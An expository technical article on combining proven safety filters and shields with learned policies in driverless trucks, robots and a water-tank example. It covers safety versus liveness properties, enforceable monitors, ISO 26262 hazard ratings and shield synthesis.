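# Hard Safety Guarantees for Some Requirements, Learned Behavior for the Rest

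## Requirements that are guaranteed and requirements that are learned

Some control systems pair a machine-learned decision maker with a short list of safety rules it cannot override. A separate mechanism enforces the rules, and engineers prove, under stated assumptions, that it does so. They leave the rest of the system's behavior to learning. Versions of this arrangement appear in driverless vehicles, robots and aircraft because a simple checker, such as one between the neural network and the brakes, can be small enough for engineers to prove properties of it. Complete verification of realistic systems with learned components remains out of reach, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026).

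A driverless truck must stop at red lights and merge smoothly into freeway traffic. The red-light requirement can be written as one rule: never cross the stop line while the light is red. *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (Urmson, 2024), from the self-driving truck company Aurora, lists some of the judgments that merging requires, such as whether to take a gap that would reduce another driver's headway, whether a car that has just slowed a little is making room, and how much more assertive to be when the truck's exit is close. Urmson sees no simple set of logical statements that would give the right answers, so Aurora encodes the red-light rule directly and trains the truck's behavior outside such rules on what expert drivers do.

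A system's specification is the full set of requirements it should meet. For the truck, these include stopping at red lights, merging smoothly and delivering the load. The guaranteed part of the specification consists of the requirements that a mechanism is proven to enforce, here the red-light rule. The learned remainder consists of the requirements, such as smooth merging, that the system pursues only through learning, with no proof that it will meet them.

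### Policies, rewards and models

A policy is the rule by which a system picks its next action, and it is often a neural network. Given a 40-meter gap on the left and an exit 500 meters ahead, the truck's policy might output a gentle steer to the left. Reinforcement learning is one way to obtain a policy. The system tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts its policy to increase the total reward it can expect. A truck in a simulator might earn one point for every 100 meters of progress and lose five for every hard stop. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a learner has to balance trying new actions to gather information with repeating the best ones it has found. On a real road, much of the danger comes from trying new actions.

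Learning from expert drivers also involves a reward, but the reward is learned rather than written beforehand. Bagnell (2024) explains in *AI Alignment* that Aurora fits a reward function to recorded driving, choosing the function that makes the experts' choices most probable. The truck then selects maneuvers that score well on that function.

The usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, define it as a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, a function giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a function giving the reward. The word "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. At a traffic light, a state might be "60 meters from the line, 15 meters per second, red" and the action "brake".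 The next state then has a shorter distance and a lower speed, with the light still red with probability 0.95 and green with probability 0.05. The learner looks for a policy that maximizes the expected value of

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A safety proof can work with far less detail than this. It relies on an environment model, a simplified description of the world that covers only what matters to the rule. For the red-light rule, the model might state that full braking slows the truck by at least 4 meters per second every second and that a yellow light lasts at least three seconds. It can leave out fuel use and the mood of other drivers. Alshiekh and colleagues allow the model to be coarse as long as it is conservative, meaning that it includes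 everything the real environment might do.

Rules also refer to predicates, which are yes-or-no facts such as "the light is red". In a moving truck, each predicate comes from a detector, often a neural network, and a rule is only as reliable as the detectors it depends on. Bagnell points out that engineers can write "don't depart the roadway" only if the system already has a meaningful notion of a roadway. Aurora's *AI Transparency* lists possible causes of an error at a traffic light, starting with the truck not detecting the signal or misreading its state, before any fault in the decision itself.

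### Safety and liveness

Some requirements can fail at a definite moment and others cannot. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction precise. They treat one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences; the program has the property if all its runs lie in the set. A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. Formally, $P$ is a safety property if every run $\sigma$ that breaks it does so irreparably after some finite number of steps:

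$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\, \forall \beta : \; \sigma_i \beta \notin P ,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of the run and $\beta$ is any continuation. A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens. Here no finite run $\alpha$ is ever beyond rescue:

$$\forall \alpha \;\, \exists \beta : \; \alpha\beta \in P .$$

Two short traces, or records of a run, show the difference. The trace *clear, clear, collision* violates "never collide" at the third entry, and nothing the truck does afterwards can change that. The trace *on the road, on the road, on the road* does not violate "eventually arrive", because the truck may arrive at the next step, and the same would be true after three million entries. Adding a deadline, as in "arrive within ten hours", makes the requirement a safety property, because the trace at the ten-hour mark shows whether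 the truck met it.

The technical sense of "safety" therefore differs from the everyday one. Alpern and Schneider list serving requests in the order they arrive as a safety property, although a failure to do so may hurt nobody. Conversely, "the ambulance eventually comes" is a liveness property, even though a life may depend on it.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "deliver the load without running a red light" splits into "never run a red light" and "eventually deliver the load". "Merge smoothly" does not split this way, because smoothness comes in degrees and does not by itself define a set of acceptable runs, so it suits a reward. A fixed limit on sideways acceleration would be a safety property, but it would leave out most of what people mean by a smooth merge.

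### The conditional form of a guarantee

The truck repeats the same loop many times a second. Its sensors deliver an observation, from which detectors compute the predicates and the learned policy computes a proposed action, such as "hold 20 meters per second". A safety filter, which is any component that checks a proposed action and changes it if it would break the guaranteed part, then tests the proposal against the rule. If the proposal passes, the filter sends it unchanged to the steering, throttle and brakes. If it fails, the filter sends an action that passes, in this case full braking.

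At 20 meters per second, with braking of 4 meters per second squared, the truck needs $20^2/(2 \times 4) = 50$ meters to stop. If the filter runs ten times a second, the truck covers 2 meters between checks, so at a red light the filter has to reject "hold speed" once the line is less than 52 meters away. The guarantee also depends on the yellow-light assumption. If a light could jump from green to red with the truck 30 meters away, no filter could prevent a violation. Three seconds of yellow give a truck that is too close to stop enough time to cross the line if it keeps its speed.

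The truck is then guaranteed never to cross the line on red, whatever the learned policy proposes, provided that the environment model holds, the detectors report the predicates correctly, and the actuators carry out their commands. If a slick road limits braking to 2 meters per second squared, the truck needs 100 meters to stop and ends up nearly 50 meters past the line. The proof is still correct in that case, but one of its conditions was false.

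Every guarantee of this kind depends on assumptions about the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) makes this part of its definition of a guaranteed-safe system, whose guarantee holds relative to a model of the world. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) requires the environment to conform to the filter's assumptions, "without which no safety guarantee can be provided". In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) prove that a car keeping a certain distance will not hit the car ahead, provided that the car ahead brakes no harder than an assumed maximum. Engineers could make this condition fail less often by assuming a very high maximum, but the car would then drive extremely defensively. At the limit, it would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still.

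The guarantee is useful because it holds "whatever the learned policy proposes". Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates this with a sorting program. Suppose nobody can verify a fast sorting program, but a slow one has been proved correct. The fast program is allowed to rearrange the list but not to add, delete or alter items, and a simple checker tests whether the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list. The output is correct whatever the fast sorter is, even a person. A truck cannot undo a bad action and start over, so its filter has to judge each action before it takes effect.

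Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out what it takes for those words to be literally true when the checks themselves are statistical. The learned component must have no other route to the actuators. The filter must also vouch for its whole set of permitted actions at once, since testing proposals one at a time is not enough. They give the example of a test that wrongly passes an unsafe action 5% of the time. A planner that retries after each rejection, and has only unsafe actions to offer, gets one through with probability $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%, within ten tries and 92% within fifty, if the errors are independent. When the filter certifies the whole set, Wan and colleagues prove that

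$$\Pr(\text{violation}) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t + \eta .$$

Here $\alpha_t$ bounds the chance that the permitted set at step $t$ contains any unsafe action, and $\eta$ is the risk left over in the design-time proof. Replacing the policy, even with a hostile one in the middle of a run, does not change the bound. But the bound grows with time. At ten checks a second, an $\alpha_t$ of one in a million adds up to 3.6% over an hour, so a filter that relies on statistical tests needs very small error rates to give a useful guarantee.

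### Measured rates and penalties

A low crash rate on the road is a different kind of evidence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the chance of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving and suggest that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer, at one in a billion. Testing for that rate takes on the order of a billion hours, or thirty billion miles at 30 miles per hour. They show that a car with accident probability $p$ per hour has at least a 13% chance of driving $1/p$ hours without an accident (about 37% for small $p$), so even a clean record over that time does not reliably distinguish it from a car that never crashes. They also argue that any change to the planning software means the test must start over, whereas a proof about the filter still holds after the policy is retrained.

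One advantage of measurement is that miles driven on real roads include slick surfaces and misread traffic lights, which a proof excludes by assumption. Engineers also need some kind of measurement to find out how often the proof's assumptions hold.

A penalty in the reward is also weaker than a proof because a driving style that breaks the rule can still earn more reward overall. Suppose the truck loses 1,000 points for running a red light and gains one point for each second it saves. A style that saves two seconds per light and runs one light in a thousand gains two points per light and loses an average of one. With a penalty of 10,000, that style loses more than it gains, but one that saves the same time and runs one light in ten thousand still gains more than it loses. Another weakness is that the learner has to break the rule to encounter the penalty.

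Alshiekh and colleagues saw this in a small simulation where a neural network learned to drive around a block, with a penalty and a restart for every crash into a wall. Without a filter, the car's reward rose over time, but it was still crashing at the end of training. With a filter, it learned faster and never crashed. In a separate test on a nine-by-nine grid, large penalties for unsafe moves kept an unfiltered robot from reaching the top score that the filtered robot achieved. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly reports that an unfiltered agent crossing slippery ground beside lava reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training. These are simple simulations, and longer training might have reduced the failures, but even a count of zero would have been a measured rate, not a guarantee.

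### Origins

The division of requirements is older than deep learning. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described Simplex, an architecture that lets a plant run new, untrusted control software while keeping a simpler safety controller in reserve. They separated safety specifications, which exclude states involving damage or injury, from performance specifications such as response time. In their demonstration, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members inserted any bugs they chose into the control software, and the bugs could not degrade the control. Two 2017 papers applied the idea to learned behavior. Alshiekh and colleagues added a shield to reinforcement learning, which is a safety filter computed in advance from a formal requirement and a model with discrete states. Shalev-Shwartz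 and colleagues at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances and proper responses on the road. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* still starts from Simplex, using it to limit the learned controller's authority without trying to verify that controller in full.

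## Choosing which requirements to guarantee

A requirement belongs in the guaranteed part only if some mechanism can enforce it, and that condition removes many candidates before anyone asks how much they matter. Alpern and Schneider's division of every property into a safety half and a liveness half is a good place to start, because the two need different treatment. Their proof constructs the halves. For a property $P$, let $\bar P$ be the smallest safety property that contains it, which is the set of runs that never reach a point from which $P$ has become impossible. Then define

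$$L = \neg(\bar P \setminus P), \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \bar P \cap L = P .$$

Alpern and Schneider show that $L$ is always a liveness property. For "deliver the load without running a red light", if delivery always remains possible, $\bar P$ is the red-light rule and $L$ contains every run in which the truck delivers the load or runs a red light.

The halves also need different proofs. To prove a safety property, engineers look for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start, stays true after every step and rules out the bad event. "The truck can still stop before the line" is an example. To prove a liveness property, they look for a quantity that must keep falling until the good event occurs, such as the distance left to the depot. A traffic jam can hold that distance constant for hours, so engineers would have to assume that every jam ends to prove that the truck arrives.

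### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limits of a monitor that watches a program step by step and halts it when the next step would break the policy. Firewalls and operating-system kernels work this way. The monitor has access only to the current run, so it cannot enforce a requirement about many runs together, such as "the fleet has fewer than one fatal crash per billion hours". It has no information about future steps, so it has to stop a run that has gone wrong even if later steps might have repaired it. It also has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Schneider proved that any requirement meeting these conditions is a safety property, so a monitor that can only halt programs can enforce only safety properties. In an online shop, for example, such a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing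 anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller may stop.

A halting monitor cannot enforce every safety property either. It cannot enforce "arrive within ten hours", for example, because time keeps passing after the truck halts. Schneider noticed this problem with time limits on access to a computer's resources, and pointed out that a monitor could enforce a limit counted in program steps. The equivalent for the truck would be "deliver before driving 800 kilometers", which a monitor could enforce by parking the truck, still loaded, at kilometer 799.

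Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turned the observation into a general criterion: a monitor can enforce a requirement only if every violation comes at a step that the monitor can block. They separate the events that a monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as the ticks of a clock. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure", because it can block logins. It cannot enforce "deliver within three time units of a request". If three ticks pass after a request without a delivery, the run is still acceptable, so the monitor has to let it continue, but it cannot prevent the fourth tick, which violates the requirement. For requirements that a finite-state machine can express, they show that an algorithm can decide whether enforcement is possible and, if it is, construct the monitor, although the computation can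 become very large.

A filter can't control other drivers, just as it can't control the clock ticks. It therefore can't enforce "never be in a collision", because another driver can run into the truck even when it is parked. It can enforce "never cross the line on red" if it acts early enough for the truck to brake, since only the truck's own motion can break that rule.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied monitors that can suppress a program's actions or insert new ones, as well as halt it. They require a monitor to be sound, so that whatever it lets through satisfies the requirement, and transparent, so that it leaves acceptable runs essentially unchanged. Suppose a program must follow each payment with a receipt before it does anything else. A monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce this, because the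 run is unacceptable after the payment but becomes acceptable once the receipt follows. An editing monitor can withhold the payment until the program issues the receipt, then release both. Ligatti and colleagues prove that editing monitors can enforce every reasonable property in a class that includes all safety properties, some liveness properties and some that are neither.

A truck's safety filter has part of this power, since it can replace "hold speed" with "brake". But it cannot withhold a steering command for ten seconds to see whether the maneuver turns out well, because the truck keeps moving. It also has no single command it could insert that would make the truck arrive. The realistic candidates for guarantees on moving machines are therefore mostly safety properties that the machine can maintain with its own steering, throttle and brakes.

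### Five tests for a candidate

Many requirements remain after this screening. Engineers can choose among them by considering how severe the harm from a violation would be, how precisely the requirement is stated, which predicates and environment model it needs, and whether it fits with the other guaranteed requirements.

Severity matters because a guarantee takes a lot of work to prove and restricts what the learned policy may do. Stopping at red lights is a stronger candidate for a guarantee than merging smoothly, because a truck that runs a red light can kill someone, while a clumsy merge irritates another driver.

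The requirement must be stated precisely enough that two engineers looking at the same recorded drive would agree on whether the truck complied. Even for the red-light rule, engineers must decide whether the truck has crossed the line when its bumper passes or when its front axle does, and whether a right turn on red counts as a violation.

Sensors and detectors then have to determine whether each predicate in the statement is true. Schneider gives the example of a policy that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The formal rule captures the policy only if its predicate for sending covers every way a message can leave the machine, including obscure ones. Similarly, a predicate for "the light is red" has to be correct for a flashing signal, a signal with a dead bulb and a temporary signal at roadworks.

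A proof also needs an environment model whose bounds are true but not so conservative that the truck can't drive. For the red-light rule, a minimum braking rate and a minimum yellow time are enough. Engineers have no comparable bound on when a child might run out from behind a parked van.

Finally, the truck has to be able to satisfy the requirement together with all the other guaranteed ones. Schneider shows that monitors running side by side enforce all their policies together, so engineers can write, check and enforce rules one at a time. But the combined rules may leave the truck unable to do anything useful. Suppose one rule forbids stopping on railroad tracks and another forbids crossing the stop line on red. The line is 25 meters beyond the near edge of the tracks, and the truck is too long to fit between the two. Starting from rest at the edge of the tracks and accelerating at 1 meter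 per second squared, it needs about seven seconds to reach the line. If the model allows the light to turn yellow at any moment, with three seconds' warning before red, the truck can never set off. Arriving at speed does not help, because at 14 meters per second the truck needs about 25 meters to stop. Its last chance to stop short of the tracks therefore comes 50 meters from the line, which takes about three and a half seconds to cover, longer than the warning.

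The truck can obey both rules in that situation only by waiting forever. One remedy is to add an assumption to the model. If engineers can assume that a new green light lasts at least five seconds, the truck has eight seconds, including the yellow, which is enough.

### Eight requirements of a delivery truck

The table applies the tests to eight requirements that the operator of a driverless delivery truck might have. The entries are illustrative judgments, and some could change for a different truck or route.

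| Requirement | Severe harm if broken? | Precise? | Predicates available? | Model good enough? | Fits with the rest? | Where it lands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never cross the stop line on red | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | Guaranteed |
| Keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a limit on its braking | Yes | Guaranteed, as a rule about the truck's response |
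| Stay on the roadway | Yes | Once "roadway" has a definition | Usually | Yes | Only if the shoulder counts | Guaranteed after rewording |
| Never hit a pedestrian | Yes | Yes | For people in view | No | No | Guaranteed in a narrower form |
| Make way for an ambulance | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Learned |
| Signal for 30 meters before every lane change | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Learned |
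| Merge smoothly | Rarely | No | Partly | No | Unclear | Learned |
| Arrive within ten hours | Rarely | Yes | Yes | No | No | Learned |

The safe-distance rule needs care because another driver can break it. If a car cuts in ten meters ahead of the truck, the gap becomes too short, and the filter can detect this but not prevent it. Engineers can instead guarantee the truck's response, for example that it brakes at a set rate until it has restored the gap.

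If the rule "stay on the roadway" treats the shoulder as off-limits, the filter will keep a truck with a burst tire in a traffic lane when it has to pull over. The remedy is to define the roadway to include the shoulder, perhaps only at low speed or after a fault.

No filter can guarantee that a truck will never hit a pedestrian. A truck moving at 10 meters per second and braking at 4 meters per second squared needs 12.5 meters to stop, and someone can step out 5 meters in front of it. A filter can provably guarantee the narrower requirement that the truck can always stop for any pedestrian already in view, assuming nobody moves faster than a stated speed. Slowing down beside a row of parked vans, where a person might be hidden, is left to learned behavior.

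The requirement to make way for ambulances is a poor candidate for a guarantee, even though the consequences of breaking it are severe. The truck has to work out where a siren is coming from and predict which way the ambulance will try to pass. In a queue at a red light, making way may mean crossing the stop line, which another guaranteed rule forbids. Engineers could guarantee part of the requirement, such as "do not enter an intersection while an ambulance in view is approaching it", but most of the skill of making way would still come from training.

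The turn-signal requirement is easy to state, sense and model, but a failure seldom hurts anyone, and as a hard rule it would forbid a sudden lane change to avoid a crash. "Merge smoothly" is hard to state precisely, which makes the remaining tests hard to apply. "Arrive within ten hours" is precise, but no model can guarantee clear roads, and a truck that has to stop at every red light may be unable to meet the deadline.

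### Who decides

The developer's safety engineers make most of these choices, usually through hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the system could cause harm. For failures of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, the procedure comes from the international standard ISO 26262. Engineers combine each possible malfunction with the driving situations in which it could happen and rate the result for severity (S1 to S3), exposure, or how common the situation is (E1 to E4), and controllability, or how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid harm (C1 to C3). The standard's table gives the same result as adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives the strictest integrity level, ASIL D, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

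A driverless truck that fails to brake for a red light at city speed would plausibly rate S3, E4 and C3, totaling 10. A missing turn signal might rate S2, E4 and C1, totaling 7, because other drivers can usually react in time. Engineers then write a safety goal for each hazard, such as "do not enter an intersection against a red light", and the goal inherits the hazard's level. Goals at level D are natural candidates for the guaranteed part, although ISO 26262 does not require a formal proof even for these. Engineers can in effect use the ratings as the severity test, but the ratings give little indication of whether a goal can be stated in terms that a filter could check.

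A truck can also cause harm when nothing has malfunctioned, for instance when low sun washes out a traffic signal in the camera image. ISO 21448 covers such hazards. Engineers look for triggering conditions such as low sun, improve the system or restrict where it operates, and test to find dangerous situations nobody has thought of yet. The results help them choose which rules to guarantee, because they show which predicates and model assumptions are too unreliable to support a proof.

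A third standard, IEEE 2846, covers the environment model by listing the assumptions about other road users that a safety model for automated driving has to consider, such as how hard the vehicle ahead might brake, how fast someone might be traveling and how long a driver takes to respond. The standard does not set numerical values for these assumptions. Whoever sets them also decides how cautious the truck will be, and a proof cannot show which values to choose because it takes them as given. Elli and Weast (2021), in *Towards a Formal Model for Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicle Decision-Making*, describe Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as a set of minimum requirements based on reasonable assumptions about others, intended to balance safety against usefulness. They see the failure of industry and governments to define safe driving as a threat to the whole field. Deciding which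 assumptions are "reasonable" means deciding how much risk is acceptable, so regulators and the public have a claim to take part.

Traffic law determines some of the requirements to guarantee. Urmson observes that the Texas traffic code contains some very clear rules but does not specify how quickly a driver should slow down after being cut off. Aurora writes the clear rules down partly because a system can learn bad habits from recordings of human driving. People often roll through stop signs, for example, and a system trained only to imitate them would do the same until engineers patched it.

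Another reason Bagnell gives for writing a rule is that some events are rare, such as a car coming the wrong way down the interstate or another driver running a red light. Aurora may have no recording of an expert handling the situation, or the expert may have handled it badly because they had never met it before. Besides writing rules, Aurora has its staff label simulated versions of rare situations for the system to learn from. Neither Bagnell nor Urmson gives figures for how often the learned system would go wrong without the rules.

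The rarity of a situation is a better reason to write a rule for it than to try to prove a guarantee about it. Engineers have little data for bounding the behavior of a wrong-way driver, so any proof about the encounter would depend on a guess. A rule such as "brake and move toward the shoulder" may still be much better than what the truck would learn from three recordings.

### Two opposite errors

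Engineers who select requirements by how easily they can formalize them will tend to guarantee the wrong ones. In the table, the turn-signal rule easily passes three tests and the ambulance requirement passes only the one for severity, yet someone can die if an ambulance is delayed. A team that measured its progress by the number of requirements proved would start with the turn signal. Engineers can make the same mistake within a single requirement, for example by formalizing "make way for an ambulance" as "pull over within ten seconds of detecting a siren". The truck could then comply while blocking the only gap the ambulance could use.

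Starting from the list of hazards helps because it shows which severe hazards have no matching rule. Engineers can then address those hazards through training and testing (a later section describes the harm when they do not). To check an individual rule, Schneider recommends deriving its consequences, trying it on particular scenarios, or turning it into a prototype and watching what it does. A truck company could run the rule over thousands of hours of recorded driving and have people review each case where the result looks wrong. This would quickly reveal the flaw in the siren rule, provided the recordings include ambulances.

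When a requirement can't be enforced, engineers can also enforce a stronger one that implies it. Schneider notes that mechanisms against information leaks work this way, because whether a program leaks depends on what it would have done in other runs, which a monitor cannot see. The stronger requirement also forbids some harmless behavior. Engineers who keep strengthening a requirement eventually forbid every run, which Schneider gives as the limiting case. Ligatti and colleagues prove that forbidding every run is the only computable safety property that no sound monitor can enforce, because even a run in which nothing happens would violate it.

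A truck becomes useless long before that limit. Suppose its engineers insist on a guarantee for hidden pedestrians, who might step out one meter ahead from between parked cars. Even with no delay before braking, the truck could travel at only

$$v = \sqrt{2 \times 4 \times 1} \approx 2.8 \text{ meters per second},$$

or about 10 kilometers per hour, on every street with parked cars. An operator might accept that outside a school, but a delivery company could not run its whole route that way.

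Excessive restriction is the easier of the two errors to discover. Testers will notice on the first day if a truck won't cross the railroad tracks, but they may not notice a missing ambulance rule until an ambulance arrives. This is a reason to start with strict rules and relax them deliberately. But strict rules can also be dangerous. If they leave a truck with no permitted action and it stops in a freeway lane, it may cause the crash they were meant to prevent. Engineers can sometimes avoid this problem by ranking the rules, so that avoiding a collision takes priority over signaling before a lane change.

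### The cost of proof

The boundary also moves as proofs take less work. The verification of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. These properties are much narrower than the full correctness proved for seL4. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes them as freedom from crashes and memory errors at chosen entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes. Still, a company that once had the resources to verify the code for one safety rule may soon be able to verify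 it for dozens. Proofs about code do not make it easier to locate a siren or predict what a pedestrian will do, however. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions.

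## Shields: ruling out unsafe actions in advance

Once engineers write down a safety property and an environment model, a program can compute the safety filter. The red-light filter needed little more than a formula for stopping distance, but the filter for a rule that involves timers or several moving objects quickly becomes too complicated to derive by hand. Alshiekh and colleagues gave a general procedure for computing a shield, which is in effect a table of the safe actions in every state.

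The running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters. A controller opens and closes the inlet valve, which lets in between 1 and 2 liters per second when open and nothing when closed. Between 0 and 1 liter flows out every second in either case. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds, to limit wear. Within those rules, a learner tries to keep the heater's energy use low, without knowing in advance how it depends on the water level.

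### From a requirement to a game

The engineers first write the rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. $G$ means "at every step" and $X$ means "at the next step", with one step per second:

$$
\begin{aligned}
& G(\text{level} > 0) \;\wedge\; G(\text{level} < 100) \\
\wedge\; & G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close}\big) \\
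\wedge\; & G\big((\text{close} \wedge X\,\text{open}) \rightarrow XX\,\text{open} \wedge XXX\,\text{open}\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line covers closing. If the valve is open now and closed one second from now, it must still be closed two and three seconds from now. The third line does the same for opening.

A standard algorithm turns this formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a run one step at a time and enters an error state as soon as the run breaks a rule. For the tank, the automaton must track whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one second, two seconds, or three or more, which makes six valve conditions.

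The environment model is a second automaton that tracks the water level. When the valve is open, the level rises by 0 to 2 liters per second, because 1 to 2 liters flow in and 0 to 1 liters flow out. When the valve is closed, the level falls by 0 to 1 liters per second. The model doesn't include energy use or probabilities.

The program then combines the two automata, so that each state pairs a valve condition with a level. Alshiekh and colleagues get 602 states, close to the 600 possible pairs of six conditions and a hundred levels. They merge all rule violations into one error state, and all behavior that the model rules out, such as a level that jumps by 10 liters, into one "paradise" state, where the controller counts as having won. The shield therefore only has to work in environments that fit the model (a later section covers those that don't).

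The controller and the environment play a safety game on the combined machine. The controller sets the valve, the environment picks any inflow and outflow within the model's bounds, and the controller wins if the game never reaches the error state. The game treats the environment as hostile, even though people running a hot tap aren't trying to make the tank overflow, because a strategy that wins against a hostile opponent also works against every other behavior the model allows.

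### Computing the winning region

The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can avoid the error state forever. The program starts with every state except the error state and repeatedly removes those from which the environment can force its way out of the set:

$$W_0 = \text{all safe states}, \qquad W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \exists a \;\forall e \;\; \delta(s,a,e) \in W_k \,\},$$

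where $a$ is the controller's action, $e$ is the environment's reply and $\delta$ gives the next state. When a round removes nothing, the remaining set $W$ is the winning region. Könighofer and colleagues note that the whole computation takes time proportional to the size of the game.

The tank is simple enough to solve by hand if levels are whole liters, so that the safe levels run from 1 to 99.

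| Valve condition | Levels removed in round 1 | Levels removed in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Open for 1 second | 98, 99 | 96, 97 |
| Open for 2 seconds | 98, 99 | none |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | none | none |
| Closed for 1 second | 1 | 2 |
| Closed for 2 seconds | 1 | none |
| Closed for 3 seconds or more | none | none |

A valve that has been open for only one or two seconds has to stay open, so at 98 liters the next second may bring the tank to 100. Round 1 removes those states. Round 2 removes the state in which the valve has been open for one second at 96 liters, because a second later the tank may be at 98, in a state that round 1 removed. A third round removes nothing, so the controller can win from all but nine of the safe states.

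The shield allows an action only if every possible reply leaves the game inside $W$. Opening the valve at level $L$ can lead to level $L+2$ with the valve open for one second. The table shows that this level must be 95 or less, so the valve may open only at 93 liters or below. The three-second rule gives the same limit. Three seconds of inflow can add up to $3 \times 2 = 6$ liters, which could bring the tank from 93 liters to 99, or from 94 to 100.

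At the low end, closing the valve commits the tank to three seconds without inflow, during which it can lose $3 \times 1 = 3$ liters. Closing at 4 liters leaves at least $4 - 3 = 1$ liter, so the valve may close only at 4 liters or above. A closed valve has to open only at a lower level. If it has already been closed for three seconds, it may stay closed at 2 liters, because it can open one second later, but at 1 liter it must open at once. The level then cannot fall further, since the inflow is at least as large as the outflow, and the shield keeps the valve open until the level is back to 4 liters.

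Between 4 and 93 liters, the valve may open or close once it has held its position for three seconds. Within that range, the learner can look for the setting that uses the least energy.

### Why the shield always leaves an action, and forbids no more than it must

A shield that starts inside the winning region $W$ never rejects every action. Suppose it did so in some state of $W$. Then for each action, the environment would have a reply that leads out of $W$, and the program would have removed that state in another round. But the program stopped only when there were no more states to remove, so every state in $W$ has at least one allowed action. An allowed action keeps the game in $W$ whatever the environment does, so the same argument applies at the next step.

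No shield can keep a tank safe if it starts at 98 liters with a valve that opened one second ago. When the starting state is outside $W$, as it is here, engineers have to relax a rule or find a tighter model.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield has minimal interference, meaning that it forbids an action only when the model makes this necessary. For example, the shield forbids opening the valve at 94 liters because 2 liters can then flow in and none out, which leads to 96 liters, a state removed in round 2. The valve has to stay open, so the same flow can lead to 98, a state removed in round 1, and then to 100. In general, from a state removed in round $k$, the environment can reach a state removed in an earlier round whatever the controller does, and so it can reach the error state within $k$ steps. A shield that allowed the action would therefore fail in at least one world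 that fits the model. The formal proof constructs such a world, in which every move that the model permits has positive probability.

This result depends on the model. If the pipe can actually deliver only 1.5 liters a second, three seconds add at most 4.5 liters, so opening the valve at 94 liters is harmless, but a shield built on the 2-liter bound still forbids it.

### Before the choice or after it

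A shield can act before or after the learner chooses an action. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, overrides unsafe choices, like the truck's red-light filter. If the tank is at 95 liters with the valve closed, the pre-shield's list contains only "stay closed". With a post-shield, the learner may propose "open", but the shield keeps the valve closed. Both placements use the same winning region and give the same safety guarantee.

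A pre-shield leaves the final decision to the learner, which can pick whichever safe action it rates highest. But the learning algorithm must be able to accept a list of forbidden actions. Könighofer and colleagues point out that popular algorithms such as proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning have versions that can, but adapting an algorithm that has no such version can be difficult.

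A post-shield works with any learning algorithm, and even with a finished policy that won't be retrained. Its designers have to decide which safe action replaces an unsafe one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, which presents the TempestPy software library, leaves the choice to the user, who might choose a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the safe action that the learner rates highest. Alshiekh and colleagues let the learner submit a ranked list of actions. The shield carries out the first safe action on the list, and chooses one itself only if all of them are unsafe. When they trained a robot on a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, only the version that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrected ones found the best route (a later section discusses rewards for corrected actions).

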